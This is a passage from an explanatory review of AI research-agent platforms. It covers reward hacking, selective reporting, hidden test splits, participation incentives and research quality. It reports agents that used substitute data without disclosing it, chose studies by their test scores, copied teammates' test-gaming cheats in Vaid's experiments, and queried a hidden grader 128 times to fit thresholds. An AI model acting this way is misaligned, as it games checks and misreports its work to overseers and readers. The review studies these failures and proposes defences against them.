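In two of the four cases, the agents disclosed the exploit before Ganesan noticed it in the scores. The agent with the one-parameter adder listed its constants under "Review risk", and the planet-hunting agent explained its plan in its notebook. Reading what agents write is therefore an easy way to find gaming, at least when, as here, they lose no reward by disclosing it. An agent trained on its payments might learn to leave the explanation out.

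Ganesan saw no attempt to read the hidden data, but did not check the logs systematically. The project also had only one operator and one search model, and some of the problems were chosen because they looked suited to search. The 8% from this one project may not hold for other research agents.

### Selective reporting without a decision to cheat

A system can inflate its results even if its model does not deliberately exploit anything. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, that carry out a machine-learning study from the first idea to the finished paper. The researchers invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that it could not have been in any model's training data.

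To test whether AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory peeked at test data, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would mean that something had gone wrong. Neither system trained on the test data in any of its 20 runs. AI Scientist v2 nevertheless reported 100% accuracy in three runs and 97% in a fourth. In five runs, its code used only part of the supplied data or a made-up dataset. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and didn't mention it in either of the resulting papers. The reason recorded in Agent Laboratory's logs was faster training or prototyping.

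Shah later described the findings more harshly, telling a conference on research integrity that the agents fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected, according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*. The preprint supports a narrower claim, that the systems used substitute data without always saying so, apparently to save time. Either behaviour would mislead readers of the agents' papers. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, told reporters that the core findings were "worth taking seriously".

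The clearest result concerns selective reporting. Both systems run several experiments and use an internal reward function to choose which one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave this function sets of five candidate studies, ranked from best to worst by their results on training and validation data (set aside for choosing between methods). The test results followed the same order in one condition and the reverse order in the other, with everything else unchanged. A sound selection procedure would ignore test results and choose the same study both times.

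| Study selected | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 trials. AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst study until the researchers gave that study the best test result, and then it chose it about half the time. Choosing this way is like testing many methods and publishing only the one with the highest score. Some of that score is luck, and readers of the paper can't see how many methods were tested.

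Two further tests showed more carelessness than opportunism. In the first, the researchers supplied two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to strings with many different shapes and the other to strings with many different colours. They corrupted the test labels so that one measure looked worse. When the prompt listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it looked worse. When the prompt listed the colour measure first, the agent reported both in 17 of 20 runs and only the shape measure, which looked better, in the other three. In the second test, agents had to pick four of 20 datasets. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a selection. AI Scientist v2 did lean towards easy datasets, which made up 47% of its choices when the prompt included the best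 previous scores and 18% when it didn't.

A platform that checks only the finished paper will miss most of this gaming. Luo and colleagues asked a language model whether a study contained a particular flaw, using sets in which half the studies did. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the code and the logs of every run. The researchers had planted some of the flaws, which may have made them easier or harder to find than natural ones.

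Even the 74% is too low for automatic penalties. With the logs and code, the model caught 78% of flawed studies but flagged 30% of sound ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submissions contain a given flaw. The check would flag 78 of those and 270 of the other 900, so more than three quarters of the flagged submissions would be sound. Reviewers could reasonably use the check to choose which submissions to read first.

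The models that Luo and colleagues used are now old, and a better one might give less weight to the test results. Removing those results from the selection step would be more reliable than using a better model, because they could then no longer affect the reward function's choice.

How often agents game a score without being prompted to depends heavily on the task. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found gaming across 17 models in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks, but in 2.9% of runs on tasks that asked for a specific program.

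### Does one agent's cheat spread to others?

Agents on a shared platform can read one another's work, so one agent's successful trick may spread to others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the design, sample size and main analysis of each before running it. The experiments covered 20,111 agents, with each model session that submitted work counted as a new agent in every round. The experiments used six commercial models, but the first 14 experiments used only OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

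Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong. The test might expect 7 when the correct answer was 8, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or to write code that recognises a test's input and returns the expected answer. An agent that couldn't complete the task was supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why. An agent could therefore pass every test only by breaking the instructions.

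Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 for three rounds. Every agent could open a file with the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. The file marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected otherwise.

In the first round the file was empty, so agents had no cheat to copy, but 133 of 408 (33%) still cheated. A later experiment traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file did. Stating how the scorer worked changed these agents' conduct a great deal, whereas promises of payment barely changed performance in the experiments by Belotti and colleagues.

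In the later rounds of the same experiment, 94% of agents cheated when their file contained a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Part of that difference may come from the problems themselves, since the cheats came from live teammates and a problem that leads one agent to cheat probably leads others to cheat too. A further experiment avoided this difficulty by controlling how many accepted cheats the file contained. With no accepted cheat in the file, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, and with one, 96% did. The share for gpt-4.1 rose from 9% to 86%, while gpt-5.6-terra went from 17% to 58%.

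The 34% comes from an experiment in which an AI reviewer read the code instead of relying on the faulty test. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw each cheat with the reviewer's verdict, and 59 of the 172 cheated anyway. Comparing this with the 33% from the first round doesn't show whether seeing a rejected cheat has an effect, because the two experiments had different set-ups and Vaid gives no rate for agents in the reviewer experiment that saw no cheat.

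Marking a cheat as rejected, with nothing else changed, reduced copying, but most agents still copied it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may act as permission, or may simply supply a method, since it shows working code for a test that every honest program fails. The effect of the labels supports the first explanation. Agents also copied rejected cheats, and agents working alone cheated more after seeing a working cheat with no author or label (12 of 60, against 4 of 60), which both support the second. Both explanations are probably right, but they call for different remedies, because withdrawing approval removes the permission and leaves the method visible to other agents.

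Susceptibility varies between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, but other Claude models may not do the same. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) also found that gaming passes between coding agents. Vaid notes that Claude Opus 4.7 copied it far more often than GPT-5.5 did in that study. Hu and colleagues found that agents built on small open models could induce gaming in stronger commercial ones, so choosing a strong model isn't enough to protect an agent if weaker agents write to the same workspace.

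### New tasks and larger networks

The habit also carried over to new problems, but only under some conditions. In one experiment, agents solved a first problem and then, in the same conversation, a second one with an empty file. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes, the share was 39%. Most of the carry-over therefore seems to come from the conversation itself, and an operator could remove much of it by starting a new session for each task.

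Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no label showing whether it had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with none. Seeing honest work fail may have added to the cheating. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, but only 2 of 314 did when the file was empty.

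However, all 3,055 agents in these networks followed the rule on a second problem. A cheat can evidently spread widely through a population on one task and not appear at all on another.

Warnings worked well if they came early. When honest agents in the networks posted messages that the test was faulty, cheating was at 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did when the file marked the cheat as accepted. A warning placed in the file above an honest agent's code had almost no effect, as 78 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 without the warning. A platform that lets agents report faults should therefore send those reports directly to other agents and withhold its approval until somebody has reviewed them.

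### Do these tasks resemble research?

Vaid's rates are not estimates of how often research agents cheat. Every problem was a programming exercise that no honest program could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. An agent on a research platform can usually raise its score honestly, which should make it less likely to cheat. Hypotheses also rarely have a pass mark that an agent can reach by writing a particular answer.

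Curated data is closer to the experiment. If a platform checks corrected protein labels against a reference set that contains a wrong label, an agent that properly corrects that record loses a point, while an agent that copies the error gets full marks. Reference sets for real data contain errors, so a platform could create this situation unintentionally. It would need to let agents dispute an answer, with no penalty when the dispute succeeds.

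This lesson applies most clearly to public leaderboards that publish the winning code along with its score. If the winner gamed the scorer, other agents can see how it was done and may take the ranking as a sign of approval. Hu and colleagues found a related problem in systems that divide work among agents, where gaming can steer tasks towards the agents that do it.

Hiding all the code would be a poor solution because good work also spreads through copying. Ganesan reports that agents competing on open mathematical problems on EinsteinArena raised one public record from 216 to 223 in five weeks, and anyone could download the best solution and build on it. A platform can keep most of this benefit by delaying publication. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Until then, the platform could show a provisional score and keep the code private. Vaid did not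 test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record stops it from spreading, although the second explanation suggests it should help.

### How hidden splits work, and how they wear out

A hidden split is test data that agents never see. Agents develop their work on public data, and the platform then runs the finished version on the hidden split to decide the final score. Memorising the public answers doesn't help an agent on the hidden cases. A hidden split also deals with the substitute datasets that Luo and colleagues found, because the platform measures the accuracy itself instead of taking the figure from the paper.

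The test data has to be completely out of the agents' reach, which is hard to arrange. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a fresh copy of the workspace for every run, with no earlier logs, no other agents' work and no test data on the disk. The recommendation follows an incident in one of its studies, in which an agent read another agent's unfinished solution through a version-control database that the two runs shared. Concealment can also draw agents' attention to the scorer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to the agents' interest in how their scorer worked.

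A hidden test set can leak even if no agent reads it, because every score carries some information about the data. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that trained legitimate classifiers, then wrote a script to choose their thresholds. The script sent candidate thresholds to the grading service, read back the accuracy on the hidden test set and kept the best. The log recorded 128 calls. The judge still marked the work as valid, although much of its lead over earlier methods came from fitting the thresholds to the test set.

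Simple arithmetic shows why repetition does this. Suppose 100 submissions are equally good, and each would be right on 80% of all possible cases. A platform tests them on 1,000 hidden cases. The standard error of each score, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.013,$$

or 1.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 100 will score about 83% on average. The extra three points are luck, and a leaderboard would reward them as skill. An agent that uses each score to design its next submission can do better still, because it can keep the changes that happened to help and combine them.

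A larger test set stays reliable for more submissions, but the size required depends on how much the platform reveals. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) calculates how large the set must be to keep the reported best scores accurate over $k$ submissions when each submission may depend on earlier feedback. With a fixed number of criteria, the required size grows with $\log k$. If the number of criteria also grows with $\log k$, the required size can grow with $\sqrt{k}$. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles $\log k$ but multiplies $\sqrt{k}$ by ten.

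Composable scores, such as separate marks for novelty, evidence and clarity, help honest agents improve, but they also make a platform's hidden test unreliable sooner. The platform could give detailed marks on the public data and only the total on the hidden data.

Platforms can also reveal less. The Ladder mechanism (2015) publishes a new score only when a submission clearly improves on the previous best, so small changes that help by luck return no information. REUSE, a newer method, tells the agent only whether the platform has promoted its new version. As *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) explains, REUSE then spreads its allowance for error over every sequence of decisions the agent might have seen. Ten yes-or-no decisions can occur in at most 1,024 sequences, which is few enough to guard against all of them. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) reports that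 in live experiments the share of false promotions was as high as 20.7% under existing methods and zero under REUSE. The drawback is that an agent learns little from a refusal.

Test sets have often lasted longer than the theory suggests, so it is unclear how urgent the problem is. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews the evidence. When researchers rebuilt well-known test sets from new data, accuracy fell, but the methods that had improved most on the old data mostly stayed ahead on the new. Studies of Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, also found less overfitting than the worst case allows. Most of this evidence comes from people, who submit slowly and usually want a method that works elsewhere, whereas an agent can send 128 queries from a single script. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* disputes a common explanation for the limited overfitting,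 that people are protected because they respond mainly to clear improvements.

A cautious platform would therefore limit how often each operator can query the hidden test, replace the test data from time to time, and hold back a final portion to use only once. The limit has to apply to operators because one operator can run many agents. *Agentic Auto-Research is Fuzz Testing* (2026) similarly proposes guiding agents' search with a frequent signal that takes little compute, and judging discoveries on evidence the search never used. The paper describes planned experiments but has no results yet.

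### What a hidden split cannot catch

Ganesan credits a hidden split and careful calibration of the scorers with keeping the Infinity Machine's results honest. The four gaming cases support the calibration much more than the split, since the repair in each was a change to the scoring rule. The adder and the quantum code had no hidden data, so the "private" score came from the same verifier as the public one, and the trick worked equally well on both. The planet search did have hidden data, and about a quarter of the claimed eclipsing binaries failed on it, but the flawed list still scored 77.5 there under the first referee. A hidden split detects work that fits only the data the agent has seen, but not a bad rule, because the platform applies the same rule to both sets of data.

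Calibration means testing the scorer on cases with known answers. Ganesan's final referee accepted none of 80 random fake claims, but it accepted only 47 of 60 known TESS planet candidates and 30 of 49 known planets in a second type of TESS image. A platform with this referee would reward very few false claims but would reject between a fifth and two fifths of the real discoveries. Agents that lose credit for correct work have a reason to stop searching, so a platform should measure both kinds of error before it tightens a rule.

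Even calibration can miss a basic mistake. In one run, the Infinity Machine chose its own problem, to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and an agent wrote the scorer. The agent got the scale backwards, so sorting networks with more comparisons scored higher. A second agent attacked the scorer with 23 invalid submissions, and the scorer rejected them all, but nobody had checked whether a better valid solution got a better score. The known record of 180 comparisons scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. Scoring on hidden data would have repeated the error. Comparing the scores of two valid solutions of known quality would have exposed it in a few minutes.

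Many hypotheses cannot be checked against a hidden answer because nobody has run the experiment. Until the peptide from Beach.science is tested in a laboratory, for example, its score can only be based on a prediction or a judge's opinion.

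## Why does participation stall, or grow beyond what anyone can review?

An operator pays for every attempt an agent makes, but a platform usually rewards only some of them. Taking part is worthwhile if

$$pV \geq c$$

where $c$ is the cost of an attempt, $p$ is the chance that it earns a reward, and $V$ is the size of the reward. This is the break-even condition for a self-funding agent, applied to a single attempt.

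If an attempt costs $0.40 and one in ten earns a reward, the reward must be at least $4 for operators to break even. With a smaller reward, participation stalls unless operators have another reason to take part, such as curiosity. With a larger one, more agents join, and if the total payout is fixed, each newcomer reduces everyone else's share. Suppose a platform divides $400 equally among all attempts, regardless of quality. At $0.40 each, the pool supports 1,000 attempts, because one more would push the share below the cost. If a cheaper model cuts the cost to $0.04, the pool supports 10,000.

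A quality gate doesn't change these totals by itself. If one attempt in ten passes and only those share the pool, 1,000 attempts produce 100 rewards of $4, and the average attempt still earns $0.40. The gate changes which agents can afford to stay, but it doesn't always favour the careful ones. Suppose a careful agent spends $1 per attempt and passes 40% of the time, while a careless one spends $0.04 and passes 2% of the time. Each accepted submission costs the careful agent $2.50 and the careless one $2.00. If competition pushes the reward below $2.50, the careful agent leaves first. The platform then has to review 5,000 submissions instead of 250 to find 100 acceptable ones.

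### Beach.science's planned reward loop

The builders of Beach.science worried mainly that participation would stall because better models cost more to run. In their planned loop, the quality gates would score each contribution, and the agent would receive inference credits in proportion to the score, which it could use to make further contributions. Weidener and colleagues argue that participation becomes self-sustaining once an agent earns more computing time than it uses.

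One agent can earn more computing time than it uses, but they can't all do so without outside money. If every agent earned 10% more than it used and put the surplus into more work, total use would grow about tenfold in 24 rounds, and the platform would have to supply all of it. Once the platform fixes a budget, agents are again competing for shares of a pool.

Early in 2026, the home page of Beach.science, also called Science Beach, listed 52 agents, 924 hypotheses and 2,206 comments. In a livestream on 18 March, the builders reported 608 agents, 2,300 hypotheses, 11,000 comments and almost 150 people, according to the machine transcript in AlphaGrowth's *Science Beach Virtual Lab Updates* (2026). The number of agents had grown almost twelvefold, but the number of hypotheses only about two and a half times. Even if the original 52 agents had posted nothing more, the newcomers would have averaged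 only about 2.5 hypotheses each. Many of them had probably just arrived, so this average doesn't show whether they would have kept posting.

The counts are also rough. A March launch notice on Product Hunt, a site that lists new products, gives 42 agents and over 1,100 hypotheses, fewer agents but more hypotheses than the home page had shown. The builders may have counted agents in different ways.

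Some of the growth may be due to the contest that ended on 13 March. Besides offering prizes, the organisers made it cheaper to enter by providing a free literature tool and 20 free credits for a deeper research tool, according to Molecule's *What happens when you give scientific AI agents a research forum*. The credits helped people get started and weren't a reward for good work. A community member's agent produced the winning hypothesis, and a scientist on the builders' team planned to check it by hand.

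Beach.science seems not to have started rewarding agents for good work by the time of a livestream held after its Product Hunt launch notice. According to the notice, hypotheses were already going through quality gates in a live pipeline. But in the livestream, one of the builders described the scoring system as part of the "next phase" and said the team was still experimenting with ways to let agents earn inference. The livestream is the more credible source because the builder described the platform's unfinished parts in detail.

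There appears to be no public record of credits being paid after that, or of how activity developed. Molecule's *DeSci.Berlin 2026* (2026), a conference report from June, discusses research agents at length but mentions Beach.science only in a link to an older post. The platform may have become less of a priority, but the report doesn't show that it had closed. Beach.science grew to 608 agents without the planned rewards, so that growth can't show whether the rewards would work.

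Inference credits would also remove only one of the obstacles that the builders report. Besides drift, Weidener and colleagues describe agents that crash and need a manual restart, and operators who worry about giving an agent access to outside services. Molecule adds that setting up an agent takes technical skill. The credits can be spent only on computing time, and it could take many attempts to earn enough of them to make up for the set-up work. If set-up takes ten hours that the operator values at $30 each, and each attempt earns $0.20 more in credits than it costs, the operator needs 1,500 attempts to recover the $300.

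Easier set-up might therefore do more for participation than larger rewards. By the time of the livestream, BIO Protocol, the other organisation behind the platform, had built a launcher that starts agents with the necessary skills already installed. The team was also working on a hosting service that would restart crashed agents and correct drift.

### Registered agents and working agents

A platform can have many accounts but very little sustained work. On Moltbook, 1.5 million agents registered within 72 hours of its launch. Yet in a study by Eziz (2026), summarised by Weidener and colleagues, most comments there never received a reply, and those that did received it within seconds. Threads on Reddit, where people post, were much deeper and lasted longer. Moltbook's schedule prompted agents to visit about every four hours, but Eziz found no reliable four-hour rhythm in their posts. The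 platform was less than two weeks old at the time, so its later conversations may have been different.

AgentPanel, a forum where agents discuss scientific questions submitted by researchers, has a stronger record of participation. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentPanel* that it ran from March to July 2026 with 467 agents and 1,508 question threads. The agents wrote 26,276 direct answers and 166,444 comments beneath them, or about 410 contributions per agent. Some agents may have been idle, but a burst of registrations alone could not account for this much activity.

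AgentPanel keeps its agents active without paying outside operators. The platform configures the agents, chooses from more than 20 language models to run them, and wakes them when somebody posts or on their own schedule. Each agent has a daily quota and may abstain if it has nothing useful to add. This is good evidence that a platform can keep agents active by running them itself, but it is no evidence that rewards would keep other people's agents active. An active agent may also make little effort and stop with most of its budget unspent.

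Steady participation also leaves people with a lot to read. AgentPanel had 284 human users, and its agents wrote about 680 answers and comments per user. The platform offers summaries on request and lets users sort answers by votes. It also limits how much of a discussion each agent sees, both to save money and to keep the agents' ideas from becoming too similar.

### Newcomers, single prizes and inflated currencies

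The participation condition is harder to meet for an agent with no record if judges consider past work. Suppose an attempt costs $0.40 and a reward is worth $4, but newcomers succeed 5% of the time and established agents 15%. A newcomer loses $0.20 per attempt on average, while an established agent gains $0.20. If an agent needs 50 attempts to become established, its operator loses $10 in the process and needs another 50 attempts to recover it. Some operators will give up before breaking even, including some whose agents do good work.

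Some designs put newcomers at a disadvantage by rule. *Bit-politeia* (Yang, 2026) proposes a community in which agents evaluate research and reward it with a virtual currency. New members start at the lowest of ten levels and move up when their group elects them. A platform can help newcomers with free credits, as Beach.science did in its contest, but an operator may register new agents just to collect the credits. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes Research City, a running system in which labs of AI agents compete for computing time. When judges can see an agent's reputation, the design calls for a lottery among proposals near the funding line, so that a small difference in reputation doesn't decide who gets funded.

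A single large prize discourages operators who can't afford a long run of losses. Suppose the whole $400 goes to the best of 1,000 equally good attempts. The average return is still $0.40 per attempt, but an operator who spends $40 on 100 attempts has a 90% chance of losing it all. An agent that depends on its own earnings would probably have to stop after such a loss, even though its work was as good as anyone's. Participation falls further if one exceptional agent wins half the time, because the others are then competing for an expected $200, which supports only 500 attempts. A single prize may suit a platform that needs one excellent hypothesis, but it is a poor way to keep many agents working for months.

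A fixed pool has the same limits when a platform pays in its own currency. Suppose a platform gives 10 tokens for each accepted contribution, and holders can exchange all the tokens issued in a month for $400 of computing time. With 100 accepted contributions, each token is worth $0.40 and a contribution earns $4. With 1,000, each token is worth $0.04 and a contribution earns $0.40. The platform still pays 10 tokens per contribution, but agents leave if they need $4 to break even.

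Yang warns that excessive rewards would cause this kind of inflation and weaken the incentive, and proposes setting the reward for new work by comparing it with classic results in its discipline. That could make individual awards more consistent, but it wouldn't limit how many the community makes. Inference credits that always buy the same amount of computing time would hold their value better. But the platform would have to pay for more computing as the number of accepted contributions grew, and would eventually have to ration the credits.

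### When submissions outrun review

Producing a candidate can now cost far less than testing it. At Molecule's June conference, a speaker said that BIOS, a research agent from BIO Protocol, could generate a thousand molecules that might bind to a drug target for about $30, or three cents each. In the March livestream, a scientist working on Beach.science said that some contract laboratories would run an experiment for a few thousand dollars. At $3,000 per experiment, testing all thousand molecules separately would cost $3 million.

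More money can't always make testing faster. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with the company's researchers, notes that even an automated laboratory must wait for cells to grow and reactions to finish. Mathematicians have a similar problem, although computers can check some proofs. Thang Luong, who led work on a proof-writing agent at the company, foresees "proof indigestion" when AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

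Some fields, however, can handle a large number of submissions. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a program can check many mathematical constructions with very little effort. Methods that generate and score huge numbers of them have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. A platform for such problems would lose potential discoveries if it limited submissions. In biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, most submissions would go untested at that volume.

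Proposal inflation, as Asaria and colleagues call it, has already occurred in Research City. One small call for proposals drew close to a hundred, out of only about 150 that labs had filed across all calls. A few tens of the 150 became projects. Asaria and colleagues explain that the effort of writing a proposal limits how many a human scientist submits, whereas an agent can write one with little effort. Agents in Research City may decline to apply, but this probably saves them little effort, because a decline is also a complete document, with arguments against doing the work.

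The hundred proposals were still manageable because three language-model judges scored each one, producing nearly 300 scores. A human reviewer spending half an hour on each proposal would need more than a week of full-time work for one small call.

### Fees, caps, triage and paid review

Asaria and colleagues suggest three possible remedies for proposal inflation (an application cost, a cap per lab, and triage before full review) but do not choose among them. Another possibility is to pay for more review. The table applies each remedy to the $400 pool with attempts that cost $0.04, and assumes a full review costs $0.10.

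| Remedy | Submissions | Cost of review | Who pays for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | $1,000 | Platform, on top of the pool |
| Fee of $0.10 per submission | 2,857 | $286 | Authors |
| Cap of 5 for each of 200 labs | 1,000 | $100 | Platform, on top of the pool |
| Triage at $0.01, which passes one in five | 10,000 | $300 | Platform, on top of the pool |
| Payment for review out of the pool | 2,857 | $286 | Winners, through smaller rewards |

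Of these remedies, only a fee directly makes carelessness more expensive. With a fee of $0.10, the cost of an accepted piece of work rises from $2.50 to $2.75 for the careful agent in the earlier example, and from $2.00 to $7.00 for the careless one. A fee of just over one cent would make the careful agent the cheaper of the two. But any fee also keeps out operators with no money to spare, and it deters honest submissions that are cheap to produce but unlikely to be accepted. Refunding the fee for good work would help, although the fee would then resemble a stake, and operators would still need money up front.

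A cap on submissions makes each lab choose among its own proposals before anyone else has to read them. But it excludes some good ideas from labs that have many, and it may exclude unusual ideas. Research City deliberately includes agents called mavericks that avoid approaches others have taken. A lab that can submit only two proposals may choose two safe ones over a maverick's.

Caps are also easy to evade on an open platform. In the table, each submission under the cap earns an average of $0.40 and costs $0.04, so an operator has a strong reason to register more labs. Research City could enforce a cap because the person who governs it also sets up the labs. Similarly, AgentPanel's daily quotas work because the platform controls the agents.

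Triage keeps entry free, but unusual work may fail a quick check. In Research City, the judge that assesses whether a proposal is a bold bet worth taking scored proposals about twelve points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the judges of method and value did. Either the proposals weren't very bold or this judge was too strict. If Research City used that judge alone for triage with a fixed pass mark, it might reject good proposals that the other two would accept. A platform can check for such mistakes by sending a random sample of rejected work to full review.

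A quick check also has to predict something useful. The Beach.science team was building eight computational gates to screen peptides for properties such as structure, stability and toxicity before any laboratory test. But the scientist presenting them said that in an earlier comparison with experiments, most computational predictions of which designed molecules would work had been close to random. If a gate does no better than chance, it saves laboratory time only by rejecting good candidates at the same rate as bad ones.

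AgentPanel's votes are a more promising filter, at least while no rewards depend on them. Judges tended to give higher quality scores to answers with three or more upvotes and stars combined. If votes earned computing time, agents could trade them as easily as citations.

Paying reviewers does not require turning away any submissions. Beach.science plans a version of this, in which its scoring system would reward an agent for taking up another agent's idea, researching it and running a computational analysis. But if the money comes from the pool that rewards authors, authors receive less. This affects careful agents first, because they spend more on each accepted piece of work. In the table, charging authors a fee to pay reviewers supports the same number of submissions, but puts more of the cost on agents whose work reviewers usually reject.

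Paid reviewers can be careless too. Between the two Beach.science counts, comments rose from 2.4 to 4.8 per hypothesis without inference credits as an incentive, so the platform seems to have enough comments, though perhaps not enough good ones. *Links and short posts on agent swarms and autonomous/agent-mediated science*, a forum post that surveys such platforms, rates the signal-to-noise ratio on Beach.science as fairly low, though it finds some agents better than others. That is one person's impression, but a human expert still had to check the contest winner's hypothesis.

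A platform that wants careful reviews could therefore pay for them only when a second check confirms the result, and cover the cost with a small submission fee. It could waive the fee for an operator's first few submissions so that newcomers aren't shut out. The waiver would work only if the platform could tell a new operator from an existing one using a new account.

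## How good is the output, and what do evaluations reward by mistake?

A platform can have honest agents, steady participation and enough reviewers, and still collect poor research. Research can be poor in several ways. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method does not improve a small language model. The report is correct if the method has no effect, and rigorous if the experiment would have detected an effect of any reasonable size. A correct report may not be rigorous, because a careless test can give the right answer by luck. The finding is novel if nobody had established it before, significant if it bears on larger questions in the field, and useful if somebody can act on it.

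*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes agents that took a few weeks to produce research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers estimate that a full review would take them months. A computer can check a formal proof, so some of this work may be correct beyond reasonable doubt, but a theorem can be proved correctly and still not be worth proving.

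### Rigorous papers with few new ideas

The largest study of research agents working together is *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, which runs a site for discussing scientific papers. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories shared a preprint server and wrote 936 studies. The laboratories' operators supplied hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most experiments trained or examined small open language models, so that other agents could check the results by running code. Maier (2026) describes the study in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

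alphaXiv both organised the experiment and led the analysis. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) adds that the preprint had not yet gone through peer review, and that the laboratories themselves reported how much their staff had intervened.

The researchers compared 202 of the agents' studies with human preprints on similar subjects from the same months. Two Gemini models rated the full texts on a 10-point scale without seeing who had written each paper.

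| Quality | Agents' average minus humans' average |
|---|---|
| Claim calibration (whether claims match the evidence) | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Reproducibility detail | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

On a platform that used these judges and scored papers only on rigour and novelty, the average agent paper would beat the average human paper unless novelty had more than 84% of the weight. An operator there would gain far more from a more careful procedure than from closing the whole novelty gap, which is worth only 0.39 points.

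The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints. The result is therefore better evidence for that laboratory's procedure than for the rigour of research agents in general.

A second comparison, in continual learning (training a model on new tasks without making it forget earlier ones), found a much larger gap in novelty. Maier reports that 90% of 166 human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. Times Higher Education gives the human figure as 89% and presents it as a result for human papers generally. In the same comparison, 76% of the human papers also proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agent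 studies. Most of the agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and stopped there.

The human papers in this comparison had all been accepted at major conferences, which select for novelty, whereas the agent studies had not been through any selection. The gap between 20% and 90% therefore probably exaggerates the difference between agents and ordinary researchers. The preprint comparison is fairer in this respect, but it relies on the two Gemini models to identify new ideas. A comparison with all conference submissions, including rejected ones, would be more informative than either.

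The agents' citations would have been a poor measure of usefulness. Báo Mới reports that agents favoured work from their own group, and according to Maier, citation chains were no deeper than chance would predict. Beach.science plans to measure usefulness partly by citations, and these results suggest that the measure could be weak even without a citation ring.

### Corrections and negative results

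Some of the agents' habits were better than those of many human researchers. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents posted a total of 32 corrections to their own claims before publishing. One agent wrote that it posted its correction at once because such a thing "should not sit unshared". Only 22.6% of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis, and once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited negative results just as often. Equal credit may have encouraged this honesty, because an agent that loses nothing when its hypothesis fails has less reason to hide the failure.

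Equal credit also has a weakness, because an experiment can easily miss an effect by being too small. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated the lack of a statistically significant difference as proof that no effect existed. Suppose a new method raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 55%, and a study tests each version on 100 separate problems. The standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the study would miss the improvement roughly nine times out of ten. With no check on this, the easiest way to earn credit is to run a small experiment that finds nothing, so a platform that rewards negative results should require authors to report the smallest effect their experiment could reliably have detected.

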